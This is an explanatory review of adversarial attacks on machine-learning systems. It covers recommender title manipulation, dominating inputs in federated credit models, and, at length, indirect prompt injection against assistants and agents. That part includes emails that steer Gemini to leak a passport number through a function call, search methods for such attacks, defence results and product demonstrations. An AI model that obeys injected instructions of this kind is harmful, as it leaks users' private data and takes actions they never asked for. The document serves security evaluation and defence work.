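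Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that querying a large commercial recommender this many times is difficult. An attacker could instead tune the title on another model, but this worked only between models built on the same language model. On the Beauty data, titles tuned on CoLLM raised predicted interest on TALLRec, which also uses LLaMA, from 15.9% to 21.1%. Titles tuned on RecFormer, which uses a different language model, lowered it to 14.9%. The RecFormer titles lowered predicted interest on both LLaMA-based models in all three datasets, so a seller who guessed the wrong model would have harmed their own product.

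As a defence, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to correct errors in the titles. On the Beauty data, this reduced the exposure of items attacked with DeepWordBug from 2.13% to 0.59%, close to the original 0.46%, but reduced it only from 2.84% to 2.01% for TextFooler. DeepWordBug's typing errors are easier to correct than TextFooler's synonyms, because a well-chosen synonym doesn't look like an error.

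### An attack that uses no shoppers

In *C3H*, Guan, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied a seller who can edit an item's title and photograph but never queries the recommender. Their main target, VIP5, compresses each photograph into a few tokens before combining it with the text. They reasoned that a phrase in the listing would influence the ranking most if it survived this compression and the photograph supported it.

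The attack scores every phrase using CLIP, a public model that measures how well text and images match. The survival score is

1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *V*),

where *C* measures how central the phrase is to the text and *V* measures how much attention CLIP pays to the matching parts of the photograph. This score is high if either *C* or *V* is high. The agreement score multiplies a weight for the phrase's position, which is highest in the title, by how well the phrase matches the photograph, so it is high only if both are. The attack converts the two scores to ranks and multiplies them to choose the two best phrases. It then deletes filler words, moves the chosen phrases to the front, and picks a crop or lighting adjustment that emphasises them.

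Instead of averaging over *u* in this calculation, Guan and colleagues assumed that the same phrases would help with most shoppers. They used real shoppers' histories only to test that assumption.

They tested nine items from MicroLens, a dataset of short videos, on 1,000 users per setting. The items' exposure in the top 20 rose from zero to 27.3% when the prompt contained worked examples and to 27.4% when it did not. For 14 Amazon beauty products, it rose from zero to 2.9% with examples and 6.2% without.

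The zeros arise because the researchers chose items that the recommender did not already place prominently. An item with no exposure can only gain from a change. On MicroLens, fifteen other attacks, including misspelt words and fake user activity, raised exposure to between 15% and 20%. A version of C3H that chose phrases at random, without scoring them, reached 17.3% with worked examples, so scoring added about 10 percentage points.

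The number of competing items also affects the result, since an item placed at random among 100 candidates would be in the top 20 for 20% of users. A tester should therefore compare an attack with harmless random edits to the same items as well as with the original listings. Nine items is also a very small sample, since a single item that reached every user would add 11 percentage points to the average.

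The same edited listings had some effect on a different model, Qwen2-VL-2B, where exposure ranged from 5.4% to 18.7% across three datasets and two kinds of prompt. C3H did better than the other attacks in four of these six cases. Guan and colleagues also tried defending with three filters for unusual content, each set to reject 5–10% of ordinary items, but exposure changed by less than 0.4 percentage points. The filters have nothing unusual to detect because the edits only delete or reorder the seller's own words and use normal photographic adjustments.

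### Payment histories

Banks also apply sequence models to customers' card payments. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* (2021) examines attacks on such models. Each payment record has an amount, a code for the type of merchant, and sometimes a time and place. A series of merchant codes resembles a series of words, so some attacks on text also work on payment records.

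A customer can't delete past payments but can make new ones, so *a* is the new payments and *u* is the existing history. A customer who plans purchases around their own statement is making an informed attack, because they know *u*. Someone who sells the same list of purchases to many customers needs a fixed attack that works after any history. A tester should also count the cost of the added payments, because they spend real money.

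### Two firms and one prediction

Pang and colleagues' credit model uses vertical federated learning, which lets two firms contribute to it without sharing their data. Each firm runs its own part of the model and sends the output to a coordinator, which combines the outputs into a prediction. In the simplest version, logistic regression, the coordinator adds the firms' outputs and converts the total to a probability. In a split neural network, it feeds the outputs of the firms' networks into further layers.

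A dishonest firm may want to control the prediction to get a particular answer, such as a good credit score for everyone. It may also want more money, because some schemes pay each firm according to how much its data contributed.

Pang and colleagues call an input *a* an adversarial dominating input if

Var[ *f(a, u)* ] ≤ ε,

where the variance is over the other firm's data *u*, and ε is a small number. In other words, the output hardly changes when the other firm's data does. The definition doesn't specify what the output should be. If *f* is the score for "good credit", an input that keeps it near zero for everyone satisfies the definition just as well as one that keeps it near one.

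The practical test does include a target, which is the label the attacker chose. It pairs *a* with each of the other firm's test records and calculates the share that get that label. This share, called the dominated proportion, is the success rate of one fixed attack. The input *a* passes if the share is at least 95%, or 99% in the stricter version.

The paper's "success rate" is a different quantity, the share of the attacking firm's records that the search turned into inputs that pass. In one experiment on NUS-WIDE, a dataset of images and their text tags, 40.0% of records passed the 95% test. Many inputs that failed the test still controlled most predictions, and the average dominated proportion was 73.3%.

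Even a low pass rate can be dangerous, because a firm that finds one passing input could submit it for every customer, although someone might notice the repetition. The pass rate matters more if the firm has to keep each customer's record close to the truth.

### What the existence proof assumes

Pang and colleagues prove that dominating inputs exist for logistic regression and for a simple split network. For logistic regression, let *g* be the output, which lies between 0 and 1, and let *m* be its mean over *u*. Since *g*² = *g* − *g*(1 − *g*), the variance is

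*m*(1 − *m*) − E[ *g*(1 − *g*) ].

The second term is an average of positive numbers, so the variance is less than *m*(1 − *m*). If the attacking firm makes its contribution more and more negative, *m* approaches 0, and therefore so does the variance, whatever the other firm's distribution.

This argument requires the model to give at least one of the attacker's features a nonzero weight, and the features' values to have no limits. Real systems would reject an age of −10,000, for example. Pang and colleagues give another proof for features with limited values, but it applies only if the permitted range satisfies certain inequalities, so it does not show that a dominating input exists for every range.

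The proof covers only attacks that push the output to 0. In logistic regression this limit matters little, because a very positive contribution pushes the output to 1. But the proof for split networks assumes that the coordinator has a single layer, which outputs its total when that total is positive and 0 otherwise. A very negative contribution sets this output to 0, but a very positive one leaves it varying with the other firm's data as much as before. The proof for split networks therefore shows that a firm can suppress a score, but not that it can force a high one.

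For split networks, the proof also treats the output of the attacking firm's own network as unlimited, but changing the raw features may not be able to push that output indefinitely. Several networks in the experiments had coordinators with more than one layer, and the evidence that firms can dominate those networks is experimental.

### The search

At each step, the search pairs the current *a* with one sample record from the other firm and looks for a change *d* that minimises

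α × contribution(*u*) + β × loss(target label) + γ × size(*d*).

The numbers α, β and γ set the weight of each term. The loss term moves the prediction towards the target label. The last term applies only when the changes are bounded. In that case, the total change to each feature must also stay within that feature's variance in the firm's ordinary data.

The contribution term measures how sensitive the output is to the other firm's features. With two possible labels, it is the sum of the absolute gradients of the output with respect to those features. With more labels, it uses the gradient of the variance among the labels' scores.

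In logistic regression, these gradients are proportional to *g*(1 − *g*), which is 0.25 when the firms' contributions add up to 0 and 0.018 when they add up to 4. Minimising the other firm's measured contribution therefore pushes the total far from 0, and the loss term determines the direction. This also makes the other firm's data look unimportant, and on the credit data the attacker's estimated share of the payment rose from 46% to 86%. However, Pang and colleagues estimated payments with the same gradient measure that the search minimises, so a scheme that measured contributions differently might give a different result.

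The search needs about 20 of the other firm's records. In the black-box version, the attacker recruits a few customers, who share the records they gave the bank. These customers also submit slightly altered copies, and the attacker estimates the gradients by comparing the joint predictions. Pang and colleagues admit that a bank that examined its customers' data closely might notice this.

Twenty records can be enough because the changes needed for different records point in similar directions. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, changes rebuilt from ten shared directions controlled nearly 90% of predictions. Larger samples raised the pass rate, but the search time grew in proportion to the sample size. Biased samples, such as those in which every record has the same label, lowered the pass rate.

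In the experiments, the 20 records came from the same test data used to measure success. This hardly matters for MNIST, which has 10,000 test images, but it could affect the results for the Vehicle dataset, which has only 946 records in total. As written, the algorithm also stops once an input reaches the required dominated proportion, so the final measurement is not fully independent of the search.

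### Results by dataset

The table shows the share of the attacking firm's inputs that passed. All the attacks are black-box. In the "ranges only" columns, the attacker makes bounded changes to its own data and has no real records from the other firm. It makes up 20 records instead, drawing each feature uniformly from its range.

| Dataset | Unaltered, 95% test | Free changes, 95% | Free changes, 99% | Bounded changes, 95% | Bounded changes, 99% | Ranges only, 95% | Ranges only, 99% |
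|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUS-WIDE | 0% | 45.2% | 35.6% | 40.0% | 32.8% | 14.9% | 11.3% |
| Credit | 25.0% | 99.0% | 98.3% | 54.1% | 41.1% | 54.0% | 41.2% |
| Vehicle | 0.86% | 96.4% | 76.2% | 87.1% | 60.0% | 57.2% | 56.2% |
| MNIST | 0.87% | 78.8% | 51.9% | 33.9% | 4.85% | 15.5% | 1.45% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.63% | 97.7% | 52.7% | 91.3% | 43.8% | 69.3% | 52.2% |

For MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, each party held half of every image. In a sixth experiment, one party held photographs and the other held questions about them. An image passed only if it forced the same answer to all of its questions, usually 3 to 10. The pass rate was 0.8% for unaltered images, 41.5% with free changes, 10.9% with bounded changes, and 21.4% with bounded changes and ranges only.

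White-box access usually helped the attacker. With bounded changes on the credit data, it raised the pass rate on the 95% test from 54.1% to 87.6%. But on NUS-WIDE, the white-box search passed the 99% test less often than the black-box search (22.0% vs. 32.8%). An attacker who knows the gradients can do at least as well as one who estimates them, so the white-box search cannot have found the best attacks.

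Knowing only the ranges reduced the pass rate by more than half on NUS-WIDE and MNIST at the 95% threshold, but made no real difference on the credit data. It helped with the questions about photographs and on CIFAR-10 at the 99% threshold. This fits the earlier finding that the best stand-in distribution for a search need not resemble the true one, although noise in the estimated gradients could also explain it.

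The range-only attacker still needs the joint model's outputs for the invented records, so somebody would have to get the other firm to process them. Pang and colleagues say the attack fails if the attacker knows nothing about the other firm's data.

### A quarter of ordinary credit records already pass

On the credit data, 25% of the attacking firm's unaltered records pass the 95% test. About 25,000 of the dataset's 30,000 customers are in one class, so a model can give the same answer for most combinations of records because that answer is usually right. On average, an unaltered record gets the same label beside 82.4% of the bank's records, close to the 83% of customers in the larger class.

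So passing the test doesn't prove that the firm has taken control. To rule out false positives, Pang and colleagues suggest checking how much the other firm's features contribute. A tester can also check whether the attack works when the target is the rarer label. If a model already approves 90% of customers, an attack needs to change only 5% of predictions to raise approvals to 95%, but at least 85% of predictions to get 95% of customers rejected.

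Random records are an even stronger baseline than unaltered ones. On the credit data, 52.7% of random records passed, almost as many as the 54.1% that passed after the black-box attack with bounded changes. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, because the random records had no intended label, but the 54.1% is weak evidence that the search achieved much. The 99% test gives better evidence, since only 2.1% of unaltered records passed it, compared with 41.1% after the same attack.

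The baseline also depends on how the firms divide the features. When the attacking party held 19 of the 28 columns of each MNIST image instead of 14, the share of its unaltered inputs that passed the 95% test rose from 0.87% to 72.4%. The model's accuracy barely changed, at 97.6% compared with 97.8%, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed that one party could usually determine the model's output. Dividing the features among more parties lowered the pass rate for white-box attacks with bounded changes on MNIST, from 34.5% with two parties to 3.2% with five.

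### Why universal perturbations did not dominate

Pang and colleagues also made universal perturbations for the MNIST model that changed the labels of about 90% of images. But when the attacking party applied them to its half of each image, none of its inputs passed the 95% test, and only 0.21% reached a 90% dominated proportion. By comparison, 33.9% of the inputs from the black-box search with bounded changes passed the 95% test.

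A universal perturbation succeeds whenever it changes the label, whatever the new label is, so a high fooling rate does not imply control over the answer. If a pattern made the model label half of the images as threes and the other half as eights, it could fool the model almost every time, but no single label would account for more than half of the predictions. The comparison does not show whether the methods for finding universal perturbations would fail if the attacker gave them a target label and let them change only half of the image.

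### Finding and stopping dominating inputs

Firms that cooperate can search for dominating inputs without sharing their data. Pang and colleagues propose a form of fuzz testing that repeatedly alters inputs and keeps the changes that reduce the honest firm's contribution score, a single number which that firm reports. From 1,000 starting inputs, a 12-hour search found 113 inputs that passed the 95% test on MNIST and 773 on CIFAR-10. On the credit data, it found 235 from 500 starting records in two hours, but about 125 of those 500 would be expected to pass unchanged.

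The researchers built a detector for dominating inputs that grouped similar outputs from the attacking firm's part of the model. On equal numbers of normal and dominating inputs, where guessing would be right half the time, it was right 60% to 85% of the time at the 95% threshold. The defender needs access to the attacker's intermediate outputs and labelled examples of dominating inputs. The raw inputs were much less informative, and a classifier trained to recognise bounded dominating inputs did little better than chance.

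Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs, also gave little protection. At the 95% threshold, the white-box attack's pass rate went from 34.5% to 33.4% on MNIST and rose from 87.6% to 96.0% on the credit data. At the 99% threshold, it fell from 44.3% to 27.8% on CIFAR-10 but rose from 74.8% to 87.7% on Vehicle. This training used ordinary adversarial examples, so the results are weak evidence about training on inputs that work alongside many records.

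In a small further experiment, Pang and colleagues fine-tuned the models on dominating inputs that the search had already found. This stopped 64.2% of those inputs on MNIST and 94.0% on CIFAR-10, with little change in accuracy. But it only shows that the models resisted known attacks. A proper test would run the search again on the fine-tuned models. Pang and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning works by giving the honest firm more influence, which would become a weakness if that firm later turned dishonest.

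*Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party* (2022) describes adversarial training as impractical in this setting because it needs every firm to cooperate, including the dishonest one, and takes too much computation and communication for real businesses. The paper instead tries normalising each firm's output, so that no firm can send extremely large numbers, and dropout, which randomly removes some values.

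A firm that controls its own part of the model can change that part as well as its data. In *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (2025), the attacker prepares changes to both its data and its local model, then uses them together during joint predictions. The attacker tries to mislead the other firm while changing its own output as little as possible. Checking the input records would miss the change to the local model, and a detector of unusual outputs would have less to find. The paper proposes an audit for the firm that receives the predictions, which uses only the results that the coordinator returns.

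## A complete evaluation: an assistant that reads mail in unknown conversations

An attack on a mail assistant has to extract a secret that the attacker has never seen. Shi and colleagues studied this problem on Google's Gemini models. They defined the attacker's objective, searched for attacks, tested defences, trained a new model to resist the attacks, and attacked that model too.

In the basic scenario, the user has told Gemini something private, such as a passport number, and now asks for a summary of the latest email. Gemini calls a function to retrieve the email, which contains the attacker's instructions. The attack succeeds if Gemini then calls another function that sends the correct passport number to the attacker's address. A program checks the call. If Gemini only writes the call as text in its reply, the attack has failed.

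### From the objective to 2,000 prompts

The attacker controls the text *a*, and *u* contains the private data, the earlier conversation and the user's request. The attacker wants to maximise E[ success(*a*, *u*) ], where success means a correct function call. Shi and colleagues replace this expectation with an average over *N* invented cases. A black-box attacker minimises the share of those cases in which the attack fails. A grey-box attacker can instead minimise the average negative log-probability of success.

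The researchers built separate data for each scenario. Each scenario specifies the kind of secret (a passport number, a US social security number or a password reset token) and the function used to leak it. That function either sends an email or rewrites the description of a calendar event that the attacker has shared with the user. The scenario also specifies whether the retrieved content is plain text or JSON, a structured format that restricts how the attacker can write.

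For each scenario, they generated 2,000 prompts, each with a different secret and a different synthetic conversation of up to 10 turns. The system instruction and the user's request are the same in all 2,000, so the success rates are averages over conversations and secrets but not over requests. The objective includes requests too. The rates don't measure what would happen if the user asked Gemini to answer the email instead of summarising it.

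The researchers divided the prompts into training, validation and test sets, with 500 in the test set. At each step, a search draws a random batch of 25 to 50 training prompts, puts the attack text into all of them and averages the scores. Shi and colleagues found that random batches were important for preventing overfitting to a few conversations. They also varied the attacker's email address so that an attack could not depend on one address.

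### Searching when most attempts fail

The share of failures is a poor guide early in a search, because nearly every candidate fails in every case. The three main search methods therefore use other feedback.

Actor-Critic uses one language model to write attack texts and another to suggest improvements. It scores each text by the log-probability of the target function call minus that of a refusal, each averaged over tokens. Beam Search starts with a plain request for the secret, adds random tokens to the end, and keeps those that make the target call more probable. It works on several candidates at once. In early tests, Beam Search was more efficient than greedy coordinate gradient at finding attacks that worked across prompts, so the researchers dropped greedy coordinate gradient.

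Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) uses only Gemini's output. A language model writes variations on the attack text, and the search keeps those that bring Gemini's output closest to the target call, measured by edit distance (the fewest changes needed to turn one text into the other). An attack fails if Gemini makes the right call but leaves a placeholder where the secret should be, but it still scores better than one that produces an ordinary summary.

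Shi and colleagues had trouble with the probability scores. Averaging log-probabilities over tokens can hide a single unlikely token that blocks the whole call. Suppose a call has 20 tokens, and the first has probability 0.001 while the others have 0.99 each. The average log-probability is the same as if every token had probability of about 0.70, but the chance of producing the whole call is less than one in a thousand. Adding the log-probabilities instead favours short calls. Both scores also penalise differences that would not stop the call from working, such as another style of quotation mark.

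Even crude changes could improve an attack. The researchers took one instruction and randomly deleted vowels and changed capital letters over 100 steps, keeping the best version. Its success rate rose from 8% to 44% on 1,000 training prompts and from 4% to 32% on 500 validation prompts. During this search, the probability of the target call correlated little with the success rate.

### Gemini 2.0 without defences

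The researchers first attacked the Flash version of Gemini 2.0 with no defences against prompt injection. In each of the 12 scenarios, at least one search method found a text that succeeded on more than 70% of the test cases. TAP, which usually needed the fewest queries to Gemini, used between 1,080 and 4,860, while Beam Search used between 12,519 and 250,375. Shi and colleagues estimate that a highly successful attack cost less than $10 to create.

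Password reset tokens were harder to steal than passport numbers. Averaged over the four scenarios for each, TAP succeeded 74% of the time with tokens and 98% with passport numbers. This is probably because the tokens were longer, averaging 65 characters, while the other secrets had at most 10.

No single search method was reliable. When the target was a reset token and the email was in JSON, TAP reached only 12.4% and Beam Search 86.4%. With social security numbers in the same format, TAP reached 72.2% and Beam Search 46.4%. A tester who ran only one of these methods could have badly underestimated the risk in one of these scenarios.

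### Eight defences, tested twice

To save computing time, the researchers tested defences only in the plain-text calendar scenario with a passport number. They first ran a non-adaptive test, using attacks tuned on the undefended model. They then ran an adaptive test, repeating the searches with each defence in place. The table shows the highest success rate among the three search methods. For the last four defences, which try to detect attacks, an attack counts as successful only if it also escapes detection.

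| Defence | How it works | Non-adaptive | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context examples | Explains prompt injection, with examples, before the retrieved content | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks retrieved text with special tokens and tells the model not to trust instructions there | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing | Another model rewrites the retrieved text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning | Tells the model, after the retrieved content, not to reveal private information | 5.8% | 10.8% |
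| Perplexity filter | Flags text that a language model finds improbable | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Self-reflection | The same model judges whether an attack has succeeded | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Retrieved-data classifier | Another model checks whether the output follows instructions in the retrieved text | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| User-instruction classifier | Another model checks the output against the user's request, without seeing the retrieved text | 0.4% | 3.0% |

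The adaptive attack did at least as well as the non-adaptive one in 16 of the 24 combinations of defence and search method. The in-context examples seemed to stop about a third of attacks, but they stopped almost none once TAP could search against them.

Against the perplexity filter and the retrieved-data classifier, the best adaptive attack was weaker than the best non-adaptive one. This does not make the system safer against an attacker who knows about the defence, because that attacker can still use the non-adaptive attack. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences make the score that guides the search noisy without making the model much more robust. A tester should therefore run both kinds of attack and use the higher success rate. By that standard, the retrieved-data classifier still lets through 68.2% of attacks, and only the warning and the user-instruction classifier keep success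 below 15%.

The warning's position probably explains much of its advantage over in-context examples. In earlier tests on Gemini 1.5 Flash, putting a description of prompt injection in the system instruction left Actor-Critic's success rate at 98.2%, while putting it after the email reduced the rate to 63.4%. Adding an example of a correct refusal after the email reduced the rate to 19.8%. However, placing this material after the email also made summaries of harmless emails worse.

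The user-instruction classifier benefits from never seeing the attacker's text directly. But the test also favored it, because the user always asked for a summary of a meeting invitation, so any attempt to rewrite the event looked out of place. If the user had asked Gemini to update the event, the malicious call would have looked much more plausible. Shi and colleagues think that the warning and the classifiers probably overfit to this simple setting, where the attack needs only one extra function call. They also point out that a real user may want the assistant to share private information with someone they trust, which the warning forbids.

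Defences can also interfere with normal use. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, the retrieved-data classifier flagged 82.1% of summaries of ordinary spam emails as attacks. The researchers attribute this to the underlying model, which had been fine-tuned to detect harmful content, a category that overlaps with spam. Spotlighting reduced the success rates of all three attacks to 3% or less on the same model, but Gemini returned an empty response to 67.8% of the Actor-Critic attacks.

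These results did not hold for Gemini 2.0, where TAP's old attacks succeeded against spotlighting 75.2% of the time. The scenario also changed from email to calendar, so the model may not be the only reason for the difference. Shi and colleagues recommend repeating the whole evaluation for each new model.

### Training Gemini 2.5 to resist

For Gemini 2.5, the researchers added conversations containing attacks to the training data. They first generated conversations with many different tools, topics and kinds of secret. They then used the three searches to find successful attacks and gave these as examples to a language model, which adapted them to new scenarios. This fourth method, called Linear Generation, produced many thousands of varied attack texts.

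Each training example also needed a correct response. The researchers ran the model on the attacked conversations with the warning in place and kept the responses in which the attack failed. They then used the user-instruction classifier to remove any that still tried to follow the attacker's instructions. Because the model had written these responses, training on them was less likely to change its behaviour elsewhere. The researchers fine-tuned the model on these examples and also used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and so does not need a correct response for each example.

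The training data included the email function but not the calendar function. If it had included both, a low success rate might only have shown that the model had learned to distrust those two functions. The researchers also used different conversations and secrets for training and testing.

The researchers' first retest reused attacks tuned on Gemini 2.0. Its 1,799 prompts covered all three kinds of secret and five tools absent from the training data. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 but 18% on Gemini 2.5. They then ran new searches against Gemini 2.5, using passport numbers and plain text.

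| Search method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues say that without these searches they would have wrongly concluded that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it is. They summarise the improvement as an average reduction of about 47%, a mean fall in percentage points over the six comparisons. But an attacker can choose the best method, and in the calendar scenario the best method lost only 5.4 points. Most of the average comes from Beam Search, whose strings of random tokens almost stopped working.

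The calendar result suggests that the training gave little protection against TAP for a tool the model had not been trained on. Yet Actor-Critic and Beam Search lost more effectiveness in the calendar scenario than in the email one, so the protection against some attacks did extend to new tools. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the training, because Gemini 2.5 is also more capable in general. Shi and colleagues think its greater capability may have helped the attacks written in natural language, since models that follow instructions better can be easier to attack.

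Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 cut the attack success rate in the calendar scenario from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the warning alone, on Gemini 2.0, adaptive TAP had succeeded 10.8% of the time, so the combination was better than the warning or the training alone, although the warning accounted for most of the reduction. The training does not seem to have badly harmed the model's general ability. Its score on a public leaderboard matched those of other top models at launch, but this is weaker evidence than a comparison with the same model trained without the attacks.

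### What these success rates apply to

The researchers reported the text with the highest success rate on the test set, which favours the attacker slightly because that text may have scored well partly by luck. On undefended Gemini 2.0, each search produced fewer than 20 texts. If 20 texts all had a true success rate of 50% and their results were independent, the best would score about 54% on 500 cases. With a true rate of 95%, the best would gain less than 2 points, so luck does not explain the 94.6%. The researchers could have avoided this bias by using the validation set to choose the text.

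Two other choices matter more for estimating the danger to real users. Every test case assumes that Gemini retrieves the attacker's text. If Gemini retrieved it in only one conversation in ten, an attack with a 94.6% success rate would work in 9.5% of conversations. The tests also ran directly on the model, without the filters, monitoring or limits on repeated attempts that a product may add.

The same search methods generated the attacks used in training and in the final tests, so the results on Gemini 2.5 may overstate its resistance to methods not used in training. The published tests also cover only text and single function calls, so they provide little evidence about attacks hidden in images or spread over several actions.

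### Reinforcement learning against one task at a time

In *Learning to Inject* (February 2026), Chen, Zhang and Tramèr of ETH Zürich present AutoInject, a method that trains a small language model to write the attack. They test it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out banking, travel, office and messaging tasks. Each of the benchmark's 949 pairs combines a user task with an attacker's goal.

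AutoInject looks similar to the Gemini study because its objective is also an expectation. For a known user task *c* and a known attacker's goal *g*, it chooses the small model's parameters to

maximise E[ reward(*x*) ], where the small model writes *x* given *g* and *c*.

However, this averages over the texts that the attacker's own model might write, while the surrounding task stays the same, and training starts again for each pair. AutoInject is therefore an informed attack, adapted to each context, whereas Shi and colleagues looked for one text that works across many conversations.

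At each step, the small model writes eight endings for a standard injected instruction, and the researchers try each one on the agent. Training then makes the small model more likely to write the better endings. All eight may fail, which would leave no way to rank them by success, so a second language model also compares each ending with the best one so far and estimates which is more likely to work. The researchers give this comparison less weight as the search goes on. Training stops when an ending achieves the attacker's goal and lets the agent finish the user's task, or after 260 attempts.

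The comparisons helped most against models that were hard to attack. On the banking tasks, removing them reduced the success rate from 36.57% to 25.00% against GPT-5-nano, but only from 97.69% to 95.14% against GPT-4.1-nano. Keeping the comparisons but never updating the small model gave a success rate of 19.44% against GPT-5-nano.

On the full benchmark, AutoInject succeeded on 58.0% of pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 23.6% for the best of six handwritten templates. This comparison favors AutoInject, because it could make up to 260 attempts per pair while the templates are fixed. Random changes to the text, guided by the same score, are a fairer comparison and succeeded on 34.0%. On GPT-5-nano, AutoInject reached 11.5% and random changes reached 4.8%.

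Chen and colleagues also report that agents often completed more user tasks when under attack than when not. With GPT-5-nano, agents completed 90.2% of user tasks under attack and 80.4% without an attack. They attribute this to the reward for finishing the user's task. But their measure counts a task as complete if any suitable attempt finished it, so the many attempts could raise the completion rate even if no attack helped the agent.

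The paper also reports that one fixed ending AutoInject found worked on 70 of the 949 pairs (7.4%) with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 58.0% when AutoInject could adapt to each pair. The instruction before the ending still changed with the attacker's goal. AutoInject had not tuned this ending to work across many pairs, so a search that did might find a better one.

Other tests used endings tuned on GPT-5-nano against different models. With one attacker's goal and 16 banking tasks, the endings succeeded 45.0% of the time on GPT-4o-mini but only 1.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. On eight mixed pairs of tasks and goals, the rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash was 55.8%. The result depends heavily on the chosen tasks, and eight pairs are too few to tell which rate is more typical.

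TAP's fixed text reached 94.6% on a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash in the calendar scenario, so AutoInject's 58.0% is not an upper bound on the success rate of a fixed attack against that model. The tasks differed, and TAP made 2,160 queries compared with AutoInject's 260. AgentDojo requires a wider range of harmful actions, so an attack adapted to each of its tasks can have a lower success rate than a fixed attack in an easier scenario.

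AutoInject also had some success against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection. On 32 of the hardest pairs, it succeeded seven times, while the best template succeeded once. Similarly, in the Gemini 2.5 retest, old attacks made the trained model look much safer than new ones did.

### What developers measured in 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes detailed prompt injection results in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 separated the results by the kind of environment the agent works in, which other developers' cards did not. In July 2026, Anthropic reported four tests of Claude Opus 5. The percentages below show how often a single attack attempt succeeded when the models were allowed to reason before acting.

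| Test | Contexts | Source of the attack texts | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | 28 scenarios | Entries in a public competition, reused unchanged | 0.5% | 0.2% | Not reported |
| Coding | 40 scenarios | A search on the same scenarios, using earlier models | 7.03% | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| Computer use | 14 scenarios | A search on the same scenarios | 7.14% | 0.54% | 0.25% |
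| Browser | 129 environments | Professional testers | 31.5% | 3.70% | 0% |

None of these tests measures how well one text works across many unknown contexts. For the benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan helped build, participants wrote attacks for particular scenarios, and the organisers kept 1,130 that worked well on several models. Each text therefore stays the same across models but is adapted to its scenario. The coding attacks are similar, because a search tuned them to the test scenarios using earlier models before Anthropic tried them on Opus 5. In the computer-use test, the search also worked directly on the test scenarios.

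The browser attacks are also specific to particular environments. The card describes this evaluation as adaptive but does not explain how much the testers revised their attacks for Opus 5.

Anthropic calls its assumptions deliberately permissive, because real attackers rarely know the target's exact setting and risk detection if they keep trying. If the searches found the best attack for each scenario, their success rates would be upper bounds on the success rate of any fixed attack across the same scenarios. But the coding search never tuned its attacks to Opus 5, so the 0.56% may be too low to be an upper bound.

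A low average success rate can also hide a weak point. All the successful computer-use attacks on Opus 5 came from one of the 14 scenarios. The overall rate was 0.54% over 2,800 attempts, or about 15 successes, so attacks on that scenario worked about 7.5% of the time. In the coding test, 13 of the 40 scenarios had at least one success in 200 attempts.

The Gray Swan benchmark also compares models from different developers. Within 15 attempts, an attacker had a 2.0% chance of succeeding against Anthropic's Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark, and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have included such safeguards. It does not consider the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro directly comparable, because competitors had used that model to develop the attacks.

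In the browser test, Anthropic's strongest safeguards scan incoming content for hidden instructions and block dangerous actions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that the success rate is zero only with these safeguards on. They also protected Mythos 5, another Claude model, against which 29.7% of attempts succeeded without the safeguards and none succeeded with them. Earlier safeguards had less effect. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 with up to 100 attempts per environment, the success rate was 8.0% without safeguards, 7.6% with the old ones and 1.4% with improved ones.

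Results also depend on how often the attacker can try. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. With an independent 4.7% chance per attempt, the rates would have been 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The shortfall suggests that attacks worked often in some contexts and almost never in others.

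The environment can matter just as much. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test without safeguards, but that in a graphical interface the attacker succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts.

More recent models seem to have kept most of these gains. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) says that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it reports, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. Haiku 5.5 was weaker than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, mostly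 in graphical interfaces.

Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol, which scored 99.99% for robustness against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. It is unclear whether the attacks were fixed or adapted to the model, so the implied failure rate of 2.87% can't be compared with Anthropic's results.

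Outside researchers have also attacked finished products. At a security conference in August 2026, the firm Zenity showed that it could take control of AI browsers through calendar invitations, emails and social media posts. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports that Zenity made Anthropic's browser extension send phishing emails without the user's knowledge, and made Gemini in Chrome delete cloud servers. Google fixed all the flaws Zenity reported to it. The other companies said they could not reproduce some flaws, did not think them worth fixing or had seen them before. The demonstrations show that attacks can get past the protections in real products, but they do not measure how often one email or invitation would work across different users' conversations.

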